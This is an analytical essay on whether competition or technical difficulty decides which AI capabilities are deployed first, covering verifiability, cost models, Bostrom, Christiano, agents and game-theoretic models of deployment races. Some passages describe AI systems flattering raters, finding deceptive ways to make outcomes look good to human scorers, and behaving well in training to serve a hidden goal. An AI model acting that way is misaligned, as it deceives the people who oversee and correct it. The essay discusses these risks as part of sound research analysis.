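# Does competition or technical difficulty decide which AI capabilities are deployed first?

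## What the question asks and what each answer predicts

Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants found mass audiences in the early 2020s, while driverless cars, which companies had promised for longer, served only some cities. People who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and the economics of technology disagree about what determines this order. One explanation is that competition does, because developers release whatever earns money or keeps them ahead of rivals, often using a system trained on a simple, easily measured objective. The other is that technical difficulty does, so whatever is easy to build, train and check arrives first, regardless of competition. The answer matters for policy because a law or an agreement among developers could change which systems come first if competition sets the order, but would mostly delay everything in the same sequence if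 difficulty does.

### Existing, offered, used

A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability, whether or not anyone sells it. A developer deploys a capability by making it available to outside users, either openly or to a restricted group. Wide use may follow much later, or never. *AI as Normal Technology* illustrates the sequence with software. Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of text, are the capability. An AI code editor is the product, and adoption begins when individuals use it to build simple apps.

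The gaps between these events can be long. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed, mentions an experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025 but had not been released. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a gap between release and use. Hardly anyone used "thinking" models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, for nearly a year after their release. Then OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the mode automatically, and use rose sharply. The need to select the mode from a menu, rather than competition or a hard research problem, had held those users back.

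The question is about the order in which capabilities are deployed, but much of the data measures use. A capability can be missing from usage records because nobody offered it, or because customers could not fit it into their work. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a macroeconomic model of AI adoption, includes the second possibility. It assumes, without estimating this from data, that the share of technically automatable tasks that firms automate rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling that may be below 100%, because checking, liability and integration all cost money.

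### How a model is made

An objective is what a system is trained or built to achieve. Developers give a model its objectives in stages, and Bengio and colleagues describe the usual sequence. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when its predictions are wrong. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task.

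Post-training adapts the base model for use, and commercial choices can have more influence at this stage. It mainly uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards outputs that score higher. The score may come from people rating the answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Both are proxy objectives, measurable stand-ins for what the developer or user wants. For example, a rater may prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and a program may pass every test but be hard to maintain.

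Developers increasingly supply the score through RL environments, which are simulated tasks with a grader. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model that learned in 147 of them. The team built most of these in-house and aimed them mainly at quantitative finance, scientific research and machine learning, where it already had expertise. The environments held about 2.2 million tasks, of which training used 30,509, and an automatic curriculum favoured tasks on which the model was improving. The model's skills therefore depended both on what the staff knew and on what it could learn quickly. Finance is also lucrative, so a purely commercial motive would have favoured it too.

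*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the one-time cost of producing environments and tasks from the computing cost of the model's attempts and the updates that follow. Long tasks, slow tools, expensive graders and failed attempts all raise the computing cost. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

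### What makes a capability hard

Technical difficulty is how much research, data, computing and checking a capability needs before it is reliable enough to use. A capability can need a lot of one and little of another.

A developer must first specify what counts as success. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects developers in a hurry to favour simple goals, because "win at chess" is a complete objective, unlike "give sound medical advice". Training then needs data, chips and people who understand the task. Developers also need to check the model's answers, both during training and afterwards. According to the AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's law", the more quickly, cheaply and objectively someone can check answers to a task, the easier it is to train a model on that task.

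*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying it. In its model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, while human time and attention limit how far the cost of verification can fall. Some tasks therefore become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push firms into deploying systems for those tasks anyway. If they are right, poor verifiability will sometimes lead firms to release bad products rather than delay them, which a record of launch dates alone would miss.

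The cost of a capability also depends on how reliable it must be. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find from experiments with image-recognition models that good accuracy can be fairly cheap, while going from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more. This is one reason to define a capability at a stated level of reliability. Software that flags suspicious X-rays for a radiologist and software that reads them alone are two capabilities, and the easier one can be on sale for years before the other exists. Running costs continue for as long as a system is in use, and models that reason in written steps need more computing for each question.

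Difficulty also depends on the setting in which people work. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty, which comes from scattered information, unclear authority and dependence on colleagues. Calculating current inventory from a firm's own records is easy in both respects. Working out employees' service dates after a merger is technically trivial, but the answer may be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and a consultant's memory, and some of these may conflict. The paper examines 522 prominent benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, and finds that only 118 claim to cover any organisational dimension. The results that developers publish can therefore make a task look easier than it is in an office.

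### What makes a capability pay

Commercial incentive also has parts, and only one of them is competition in the strict sense.

The size of the market comes first. Li and colleagues work out what a system is worth to a single buyer. Let *W* be the wages the firm pays for a task, δ the share of the task that AI could in principle take over, and *r* the fraction of that share's labour that the system saves at its accuracy. Labour alone costs *W*. With the system the firm pays (1 − δ*r*)*W* in wages plus κ, the cost of building and running it. Adoption pays when

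δ*r* × *W* > κ.

If a firm spends $1 million on inspection, half of that work is visual, and a system saves 80% of the cost of the visual half, the firm saves $400,000 and will pay no more than that for the system. The most it will pay therefore depends as much on its wage bill as on the system's skill.

Spreading the fixed cost over many buyers changes what is worth building. Li and colleagues estimate that if every firm had to develop its own system, automation would be worth its cost for only 10.8% of the wages attached to vision work that machines could technically do. If the whole United States economy shared one system, the figure would be 99.6%. The two calculations assume the same technology and differ only in the number of customers. Li and colleagues treat the shared case as an upper bound, and it assumes that the same system suits everyone who does the same task.

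Competitive pressure is the expected loss of customers, revenue, staff or standing to a rival that acts first. A first-mover advantage is the extra market share or learning that goes to whoever deploys first. A monopolist would also build profitable capabilities, so evidence that developers pursue profit does not by itself show that competition drives them.

A developer may also want a capability for its own use. A company that writes a lot of software, for example, benefits from a good coding model even before selling access to it. Internal use does not count as deployment to outsiders, but it offsets part of the development cost, which makes a later product look cheaper to develop.

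### A ranking rule

These pieces fit into a simple rule. A developer deploys a capability when

*R* + *F* > *D* + *C* + *L*,

where *R* is expected revenue, *F* the value of being first, *D* the cost of development, *C* the running cost and *L* the expected cost of liability when something goes wrong. The difference between the two sides is the net value. A developer with too few staff and chips to do everything at once starts with the highest net value and works down (strictly, it should rank by net value per chip or per engineer, but the simpler version is enough here).

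Suppose there are four tasks. The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars, and measure nothing real.

| Task | Revenue | Development | Running | Liability | Net value, no rivalry | Net value, being first worth 10% of revenue | Net value, being first worth 20% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code in an editor | 100 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Composing themed crosswords | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
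| Reading X-rays without a radiologist | 150 | 90 | 20 | 60 | −20 | −5 | 10 |
| Transcribing damaged records in a rare script | 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 | −45 | −44.5 | −44 |

Without rivalry, the developer ships only code completion. When being first is worth 10% of revenue, the ranking doesn't change. At 20%, the X-ray reader overtakes the crosswords and becomes worth building. Code completion stays on top under any plausible amount of rivalry, because the X-ray reader would overtake it only if being first were worth more than 1.6 times revenue.

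The order of deployment depends less on how much being first is worth than on how much that value varies between tasks. Adding a flat $25 million to every task, as if rivals were equally close behind on all of them, makes three of the four worth deploying but doesn't change their order. In general, one task overtakes another only when the difference between their first-mover values exceeds the difference between their net values without rivalry. Competition can therefore make a whole industry release earlier without changing the order of releases. Evidence that competition speeds up deployment is often offered as evidence that it decides what is deployed first, which is a different claim.

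The rule leaves out some effects of rivalry. When several firms sell the same thing, the price drops and *R* falls for all of them. A developer in a hurry can also cut *D* by testing less and accepting a larger *L*. The result is a race to the bottom when all the rivals do this even though each would prefer that everyone wait.

### Four kinds of case

Both explanations are consistent with the rule. They differ on which of its terms vary enough between tasks to determine the order of deployment. Sorting capabilities by difficulty and by profit shows where their predictions differ.

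| | Profitable | Unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Both explanations predict early deployment | Difficulty predicts early deployment; competition predicts late or none |
| **Hard** | Difficulty predicts late deployment; competition predicts heavy spending and early, perhaps premature, release | Both explanations predict late deployment or none |

Most of the famous examples don't distinguish between the two answers, because both predict them. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered in chat, images and short bursts of code, where people can check the output in seconds. Each of the three also had an enormous potential market, so their early deployment fits competition as well as difficulty.

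Easy tasks that nobody pays for and hard tasks that many people would pay for can help distinguish the two answers, but both are awkward to study. An easy capability that no company offered leaves little trace. A hobbyist may have built it anyway, which would be evidence that difficulty decides, but only if someone noticed. For a hard and profitable task, such as driving a car without a driver, researchers have to decide what counts as deployment. A restricted service in a few cities could be classed as an early release or a late one.

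### Money lowers difficulty

A deeper problem with the table is that its rows and columns are not independent. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers of different sizes on tasks of different complexity. On a task with 500 possible categories, a small training effort produced a system able to replace about 35% of the human labour. On the same task, four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times larger raised the figure to about 75%. Somebody who assessed the task only after this spending would call it fairly easy, but that assessment would reflect the budget as much as the task.

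Companies invest in the capabilities they expect to be profitable, and that investment can make those capabilities easier to build, so past competition partly determines technical difficulty today. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites economists' argument that the direction of technical change is "endogenous to incentives", meaning that incentives help shape it. The paper adds that publication norms, leaderboards and benchmark design steer research. Coding shows the effects of both technical difficulty and competition. Software had automatic tests long before language models existed, which is a technical advantage. But developers have also built many coding environments, and they would have had less reason to do so if coding products did not sell.

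Economists met the same obstacle decades ago, when they debated whether market demand pulls innovation or technical breakthroughs push it. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, notes that Adam Jaffe's 1988 study could not separate the two when explaining productivity growth. Hötte used patents and sales between industries to study 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. Her results support push. Innovation in supplying industries drove later growth and innovation, but she did not find that demand drove either. This gives some support to the difficulty explanation, though patents capture radical inventions better than they capture products, and manufacturing is very different from chatbots. Hötte also found that innovation depends strongly on earlier innovation in the same industry. A field that attracts money early, for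 whatever reason, may therefore keep looking technically promising long after that reason no longer applies.

A cleaner test needs something that changes competition or technical difficulty without changing the other. A rival's surprise launch raises the pressure on a developer overnight without changing how hard the task is. Heavy funding helps test the role of difficulty, because if a capability still hasn't arrived after years of it, neglect is no longer a good explanation.

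## Arguments that pressure favours simple objectives

The best-known argument that pressure favours simple objectives is about machines far more intelligent than people. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) examined what goals such a machine might have, and in a later book Bostrom added that a programmer in a hurry would give it a simple one. He was worried about human extinction and wasn't predicting which products companies would release, but his claim about hurried programmers also applies to ordinary products. Most later arguments about competition and objectives either correct that claim or replace it.

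### Simple goals and hurried programmers

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. For example, a machine could be brilliant at planning while its only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He adds, without developing the point, that it would be easier to create an AI with a goal like this than one with human-like values. He also cautions in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a very intelligent machine a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

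Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that a simple goal is easier for people to code and easier for an AI to learn. He compares a program that counts how many digits of pi a computer has stored, which most programmers could write, with one that measures human flourishing or global justice, which nobody knows how to write. He therefore expects a programmer to choose a simple goal if they want the quickest route to a working system and don't much care what it does, as long as it looks intelligent.

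The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence doesn't bring a particular goal with it, so the goal has to come from somewhere else.
2. Simple goals are cheaper to supply than goals that reflect what people care about.
3. A developer in a hurry supplies the cheapest goal that makes the system work.
4. Without a special effort, the first very capable system may therefore have a simple goal.

The argument depends on haste rather than competition, and a lone inventor can be impatient too. Elsewhere, the book describes reasons for haste in a story about a project that is about to switch on a powerful machine. In that story, large industries have a stake in the technology, governments see it as vital to their economies and armies, scientists have built careers on it, and the safety measures are mostly rituals that slow nobody down. These conditions make haste plausible, but whether it leads to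 simple goals still depends on step 2.

The argument also implies that, in this case, competition and technical difficulty favour the same order of deployment. A hurried developer picks the simple goal because it is technically easy, so pressure strengthens an order that difficulty had already set.

The more development time a simple goal saves, the more strongly competition favours it. Suppose that only the first developer to finish earns anything, and that a rival has a 5% chance of finishing in any given month. A system with a simple goal takes six months to build and one with a complicated goal takes 24. The chance of finishing before the rival is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, for the simple system and 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, for the complicated one. Ignoring development costs, the complicated system must be worth about two and a half times as much to be the better choice. If it took seven months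 instead of 24, it would need to be worth only about 5% more. The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument depends mostly on step 2.

### Possible goals and likely goals

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that many readers treat step 1 as if it established step 4. The possibility that a brilliant machine could have a strange goal gives almost no information about how likely such a goal is. The claim that simple goals are easier is separate and stronger, and it needs its own evidence. The essay lists several ways it might not matter. Human-compatible goals might be about as easy to instil as any others, and the vast majority of developers want them. Even if they are much harder to instil, software engineers' strong wish not to wipe out the world could outweigh the difficulty.

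For ordinary products, customer demand rules out the simplest objectives, such as counting grains of sand, because nobody would buy a machine that does that. The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim, that developers under pressure choose the proxy objectives that are easiest to specify and measure among those that lead to a saleable product.

### Coded goals and learned goals

Step 2 is most convincing if a programmer has to write the goal by hand. Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language contains that word, so the programmer must define it, then define the terms in the definition, and so on until only mathematical operators and memory addresses remain. If this were the only way to specify a goal, a complicated one would take a prohibitive amount of work, and a hurried developer would avoid it.

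Developers of language models avoid having to define a good answer by training on people's ratings of a model's answers, just as a program can be trained to recognise dogs without anyone defining a dog.

Researchers disagreed about whether examples can replace a definition long before chatbots. *Magical Categories*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is part of an argument with Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn what human happiness looks like, for instance from smiles. Yudkowsky feared that such a machine might be satisfied with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky shouldn't assume the system would be too crude to make distinctions that are trivial for people. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, was similarly unconvinced by Bostrom's book, particularly its view that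 making a machine behave ethically is especially difficult.

Hibbard was right on the narrow point about smiles, since current image models can easily distinguish a face from a drawing of one. A milder, commercial version of Yudkowsky's worry is the chatbot that flatters people because raters reward flattery. Learning from examples removes the work of writing a definition, but the model learns whatever behaviour is rewarded in the examples.

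Developers still use hand-written objectives. When a model trains on programming tasks, for example, the tests that grade its programs are code that somebody wrote. Pre-training also uses a very simple objective, predicting the next piece of text. Developers use it because it produces broad abilities, and the resulting model can discuss justice although nobody has defined the word for it. Because a simple training signal can produce complicated behaviour, the contrast between counting digits and measuring flourishing is a less useful guide to what developers will build.

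### Knowing what people want

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, followed people's directions and kept within moral constraints fairly well. Many people asked whether Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they had thought. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that specifying human values had turned out to be less hard than the older writing implied, because a model that people can question already contains a reasonable approximation of them. Some readers took his claim to be broader than it was, and he added a note at the top saying that he wasn't accusing MIRI of believing that AIs would never understand human values.

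At least one participant in the discussion who had held the older view agreed that opinion had shifted. By this account, people around 2007 expected that only a superintelligence could put human values into a convenient form, and that once one existed it would be too late to use them. By 2023 a well-trained language model could do it.

Defenders of the older argument reply that it was always about what a machine pursues, not what it understands. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile and which does so by interfering with their facial muscles or brain chemistry. A clever machine would know that its makers meant something else, but it would still pursue smiles. If the defenders are right, GPT-4's good answers to moral questions show what it knows but are little evidence of what a more powerful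 system would pursue.

The two sides also disagree about how training works. The defenders argue that training on almost anything helps to expose flaws in reasoning, because a flaw that causes errors in chemistry will probably cause errors in economics too. They say bad preferences aren't corrected this way, because a system that doesn't care about human welfare can predict the economy as well as one that does. On their view, good preferences therefore need training aimed directly at them.

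Their critics answer that the trainers decide what gets corrected. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct as much as false predictions. The corrections also become finer as training continues, so a system that has learned never to lie can then learn the exceptions, such as lying to protect someone from a murderer. The defenders object that a system with some unrelated goal might work out that behaving well would serve that goal. The trainers couldn't then distinguish it by its scores from a system that had the intended goal.

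This last objection concerns systems that can reason about their own training, and it is hard to settle by looking at products. A company selling a chatbot needs only an objective good enough to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits. By that standard Barnett has the better case. "Answer helpfully and decently" is far too complicated to write in code, yet developers specified it well enough to sell chatbots to a mass market. The gap in difficulty between simple and complicated objectives has shrunk, at least for this kind of product, so a hurried developer has less reason to prefer simple ones. The defenders' case would matter more for the order of deployment if the gap grew again as systems became more capable.

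### Objectives that are easy to check

Learning from examples does little to make answers easier to check, and the difficulty of checking still varies enormously between tasks. Wei discusses this variation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily its answers can be verified, and that AI will solve every solvable task whose answers are easy to check. He breaks verifiability into five conditions. The table applies them to a program that comes with thorough tests and to inventing a healthy diet, which is one of his examples of a task that is hard to check. The entries for the diet are rough judgements.

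| Condition | Meaning | Program with thorough tests | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly |
| Fast to verify | Checking takes seconds | Usually | No, it takes years |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | No, each needs volunteers |
| Low noise | The check closely tracks real quality | Mostly | No, people differ and cheat |
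| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Yes, in principle |

Being easy to check is different from being simple. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers is simple, but checking the sum takes about as long as working it out. A diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose but much longer to test. Wei thinks verifiability matters because quick, reliable checks let a neural network make many adjustments during training, each guided by a clear signal. He says this need for fast repetition is why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

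His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, tests them and keeps improving the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can check and rank any proposed answer almost instantly. The system also needs to solve only that one problem, so its solution doesn't have to carry over to others.

There is less evidence for the law itself. Wei points out that most benchmarks proposed so far are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also says that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there would be few famous unsolved benchmarks that are hard to verify whether or not the law is true. He doesn't measure verifiability or ease of training, so "proportional" is best read as "goes up with". Audits also find that development effort is concentrated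 in verifiable domains, so fast progress there may partly reflect that effort.

Taken alone, the law is a version of the difficulty explanation, because it does not cover profit or deployment. Sudoku puzzles meet its conditions about as well as any task does, so it predicts that AI will be able to solve them. But few people would pay for a Sudoku solver, and the law gives no reason to expect a company to sell one. It also sets no date, although Wei separately expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

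Verifiability and profit are nevertheless connected in practice. Customers will pay more for work they can check themselves, so verifiability makes a model easier to sell as well as easier to train. Companies can also lower technical difficulty by paying people to make a task more verifiable, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests in advance.

### The cost of a safer design

Other arguments about competition don't assume that a developer under pressure will settle for something simple. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, wants systems that serve human interests and can compete with systems that don't, so he uses powerful, possibly unsafe designs as benchmarks. The further a safe design falls short of the benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on safety and accept the risk.

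One benchmark that Christiano described in 2018 combines several components that developers train at the same time. One component predicts what will happen after each action. Another predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and its expected results. A third searches for sequences that will score highly, using roughly the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. People then score the most promising sequences, and the score predictor learns from their scores. He thinks that with very powerful networks such a system could plausibly outcompete people by a wide margin.

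He also thinks it would be dangerous. As the system improves, people can no longer follow the reasons for its actions and can judge only whether the results look good. There are usually far more ways to make a camera show a good outcome than to bring one about, so a powerful search is likely to find the deceptive ones. Many different networks could also score well in training while pursuing the wrong goals, and they might behave badly in new situations.

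The objective in this design comes from human judgement and is as complicated as the judges' opinions. It is still a proxy, because the system learns to please the people who score it. Developers would adopt the design for its powerful search and would also get the proxy.

The ranking rule from the previous section can express the choice. Let *g* be what a developer gives up by choosing the safer design, including lost revenue, extra development and running costs, and a smaller chance of being first. Let *L*₁ be the expected liability from the unsafe design and *L*₂ the expected liability from the safer one. A developer that cares only about profit chooses the safer design if

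*L*₁ − *L*₂ > *g*.

Rivalry increases *g* because a delay now means losing customers. Christiano's research is meant to reduce *g* by finding safe designs that perform nearly as well. A stricter liability law would change the left-hand side.

The argument depends on how large *g* is in practice, which Christiano's account doesn't estimate. It is also more directly about how developers will build a capability than about which one they will build first. It bears on the order only if some capabilities are harder to make safe than others. A careful industry would then release those capabilities later than the rest, and pressure would lead developers to release them earlier. Technical difficulty would still set part of the order, but pressure would determine how much of the difficult work developers could skip.

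### The appeal of agents

A similar argument concerns agents, which plan and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argues that a very intelligent system need not be an agent, because a program of any intelligence could choose actions without rating their consequences by some simple function. He still thinks advanced systems will quite likely be goal-directed by default because of economic efficiency.

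In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Wei Dai wrote that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free". The developer only has to supply the goal, because the agent is designed to search for an efficient way to reach it. Most alternatives keep a person involved in the decisions, so their developers have to solve both efficiency and safety. Dai suspected that competitive pressure might push those alternatives into becoming approximate agents anyway.

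Shah replied that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient, because the harm from the catastrophe counts against it. People might build it anyway if they underestimated the danger or were in a race. He hoped that evidence of the danger would convince everyone involved, leaving safer alternatives with less competition. His argument is strongest when efficiency is measured for society as a whole. A single company would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so an agent that is inefficient for society could still be profitable for its developer.

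Under this argument, the market rewards the more capable design, which reverses the claim about simple objectives. One alternative Shah lists is a system that takes its goals from people in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It wouldn't stop its user from changing the goal, because it would understand that the user doesn't want to be stopped. Another is a set of limited services, such as a planner that works for an hour and a separate program that carries out the next step of the plan.

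Chat assistants are fairly close to the system with common sense, and they reached a mass audience before agents that work for long periods without supervision. If efficiency alone had set the order, agents should have come first. Reliability is one likely reason they didn't. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if mistakes are independent and it can't correct them. This is less of a problem for a chat assistant, because its user reads each answer and can ask again. The market may well prefer agents, as Dai expected, but companies can't deploy them successfully until they work reliably.

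### Whose goals the system serves

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment, which helps explain which objectives companies have reason to get right. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society as a whole, including everyone it affects. The difference lies mostly in externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction.

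They illustrate a failure of direct alignment with Ted, who develops a program to screen job applications and wants it to be free of racial bias. He leaves race out of the training data, but the program learns to use names, addresses and schools instead, and its decisions are still biased. Their example of a failure of social alignment is Mark, whose recommendation system maximises the time and attention people give to a social network, as he asked. Mark learns that it is greatly increasing political polarisation and doesn't change it.

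Korinek and Balwit trace failures of direct alignment to three sources: the operator can be wrong about its own goals, it can convey them badly, or the system can turn them into the wrong actions. All of these harm the operator, so a company has a commercial reason to fix them, and competition strengthens that reason if customers can move to a rival. A company has much less reason to reduce harm to people who aren't its customers. Korinek and Balwit therefore think social alignment will generally require intervention from outside, through laws and social norms as well as markets and the technical design of systems.

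Whether a failure is one of social alignment depends on what the operator wants. If Ted hadn't cared about racial bias, the same program making the same decisions would have been a failure of social alignment. Competition wouldn't necessarily correct it, because Ted's customers are employers, and the applicants whom the program unfairly rejects can't switch to a competitor.

The distinction also affects verifier's law. One of Wei's conditions is that the check should track the quality of the solution, but people can mean different things by quality. Clicks are a good measure for a company that sells advertising, though not for somebody worried about polarisation. Engagement is an excellent objective for the company because it is closely related to revenue and can be measured quickly for millions of people at once. This is probably the best surviving case for the claim that pressure favours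 simple measures, and it works because the parts of the objective that the measure leaves out are harms to other people.

More capable systems add to the problem. Korinek and Balwit note that an operator must give a system some freedom of action to benefit from its abilities, and that this freedom causes trouble when the system's goals are wrong. The agents that companies would most like to sell therefore also have the most room to harm outsiders.

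In the ranking rule, harm to outsiders counts only as expected liability, so it matters only if a court or regulator would make the developer pay for it. Suppose two products are equally difficult to build and equally profitable, but one damages people who never use it. Without liability, a developer has no commercial reason to release the harmless one first. A law that made the developer pay for the damage could put the harmful product last without making it any harder to build.

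## Economic models of deployment timing and task choice

Legal liability for harm and a developer's own doubts about safety can both delay a product, though competition can lead the developer to ignore those doubts. Economists have modelled when firms release a capability, how accurate they make it and where they direct research. A model can't show what companies did, but it can show which conditions a claim depends on, and those conditions are often easier to check than the claim.

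### Two firms with an untested product

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms, each with a finished AI product that it doesn't know is safe. In the first of two periods, each firm either deploys its product or holds it back for beta testing. Deployment reveals to everyone whether the product is safe. Only the firm that runs a beta test learns the result, and the test can miss an unsafe product, though it never flags a safe one. In the second period, a firm withdraws its product if it has proved unsafe, and a firm that waited decides whether to deploy.

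Five numbers describe the situation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Probability that a firm's product is unsafe |
| ρ | How closely the two firms' risks are linked, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe) |
| β | Probability that testing catches an unsafe product |
| *k* | Share of the market that an early firm keeps when its rival enters later, between ½ and 1 |
| *L* | Liability that a firm pays if it alone sells an unsafe product |

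The model sets the per-period profit of a firm that sells a safe product without competition to 1 and measures everything else against it. If both firms sell at once, each gets half the profit or pays half the liability. In the ranking rule, λ*L* is the expected liability and *k* gives the value of being first.

Choi and colleagues expect the risks to be linked because most developers adapt a small set of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, and so may inherit the same flaws. The probability that both products are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), which grows as the link gets closer. With a perfect link and two periods that count equally, a firm's expected payoffs are:

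| First-period choices | Expected payoff to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both deploy | (1 − λ) − ½λ*L* |
| The firm deploys and its rival waits | (1 − λ)(1 + *k*) − λ*L* |
| The firm waits and its rival deploys | (1 − λ)(1 − *k*) |
| Both wait | ½[(1 − λ) − λ*L*(1 − β²)] |

A firm that waits while its rival deploys never pays liability, because it learns from the rival's experience whether its own product is safe. When both wait, they depend on their tests. If both tests miss the danger, the firms share the liability, and if only one test misses it, that firm pays all of it. These two cases give the term 1 − β².

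When the link is weaker, a rival's failure is less informative, and a firm with a safe product may face no competitor in the second period. A waiting firm acts on its own test alone if that test is good enough relative to the strength of the link.

### Both firms deploy too early

The following examples use invented figures. A safe product earns $100 million per period without competition, the liability is also $100 million, and the two products are either both safe or both unsafe.

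Suppose that the products have a 55% chance of being unsafe, tests are perfect, and an early firm keeps 80% of the market. If both firms deploy at once, there is a 45% chance that each earns $50 million in both periods and a 55% chance that each pays $50 million, for an average of $17.5 million. If both wait, each earns $50 million in the second period with a probability of 45%, or $22.5 million on average. The same method gives the other two payoffs (in millions of dollars, for the firm whose choice is in the left-hand column):

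| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm deploys early | 17.5 | 26 |
| Firm waits | 9 | 22.5 |

Each firm does better by deploying early, whether or not its rival does, so both deploy early and each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. A firm that deploys alone loses an average of $10 million in the first period, but it gains an extra 30 percentage points of market share, worth $13.5 million in the second.

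If the chance that the products are unsafe rises to 60%, the firms face a different problem:

| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm deploys early | 10 | 12 |
| Firm waits | 8 | 20 |

A firm now prefers to wait if its rival waits and to deploy if its rival deploys. Each firm earns $20 million if both wait and $10 million if both rush, and in either case neither could earn more by changing only its own choice. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in this case to fear of missing out.

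The outcome also depends on whether the two products' risks are linked. At a 55% risk, making the risks independent reduces the chance that both products are safe from 45% to about 20%. The bigger market share is then worth only about $6 million, because an early firm is less likely to face a rival in the second period. That covers the $5 million loss from deploying alongside a rival but not the $10 million loss from deploying alone, so a rush becomes one of two possible outcomes instead of the only one.

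### Each firm waits for the other

Now suppose that the chance of an unsafe product is 60%, testing catches 70% of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps only 55% of the market:

| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm deploys early | 10 | 2 |
| Firm waits | 18 | 4.7 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. So both wait, and together they earn $9.4 million, although they would have earned $20 million if even one had deployed early. Deployment is a useful experiment here because testing misses so much, but the firm that deploys first bears the risk, while its rival learns the result without taking that risk. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

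A stronger first-mover advantage solves this problem. If an early firm could keep 65% of the market, one firm would deploy and the other would wait for the result, which gives the pair their full $20 million. Above 75%, both would deploy early and the total would be the same. The advantage that caused a damaging rush when tests were perfect therefore helps both firms when tests are poor. Judging whether competition makes firms deploy too early requires knowing how much they could have learned by waiting.

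### The three regimes

When the liability equals one period's profit and the periods count equally, a firm deploys immediately if the risk is below 50%, and that is also best for the two firms together. Above 50%, Choi and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the race-to-the-bottom regime, competition can make firms rush to deploy. In the insufficient-entry regime, it can cause too little early deployment. In the no-distortion regime, the risk is so high that no firm deploys early, with or without competition.

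The market is in the race-to-the-bottom regime if *k* is greater than λ/(2 − 2λ), which gives these thresholds:

| Chance that a product is unsafe | Share an early firm must keep for the race-to-the-bottom regime |
|---|---|
| 55% | More than 61% |
| 60% | More than 75% |
| 65% | More than 93% |
| 67% or higher | Not possible |

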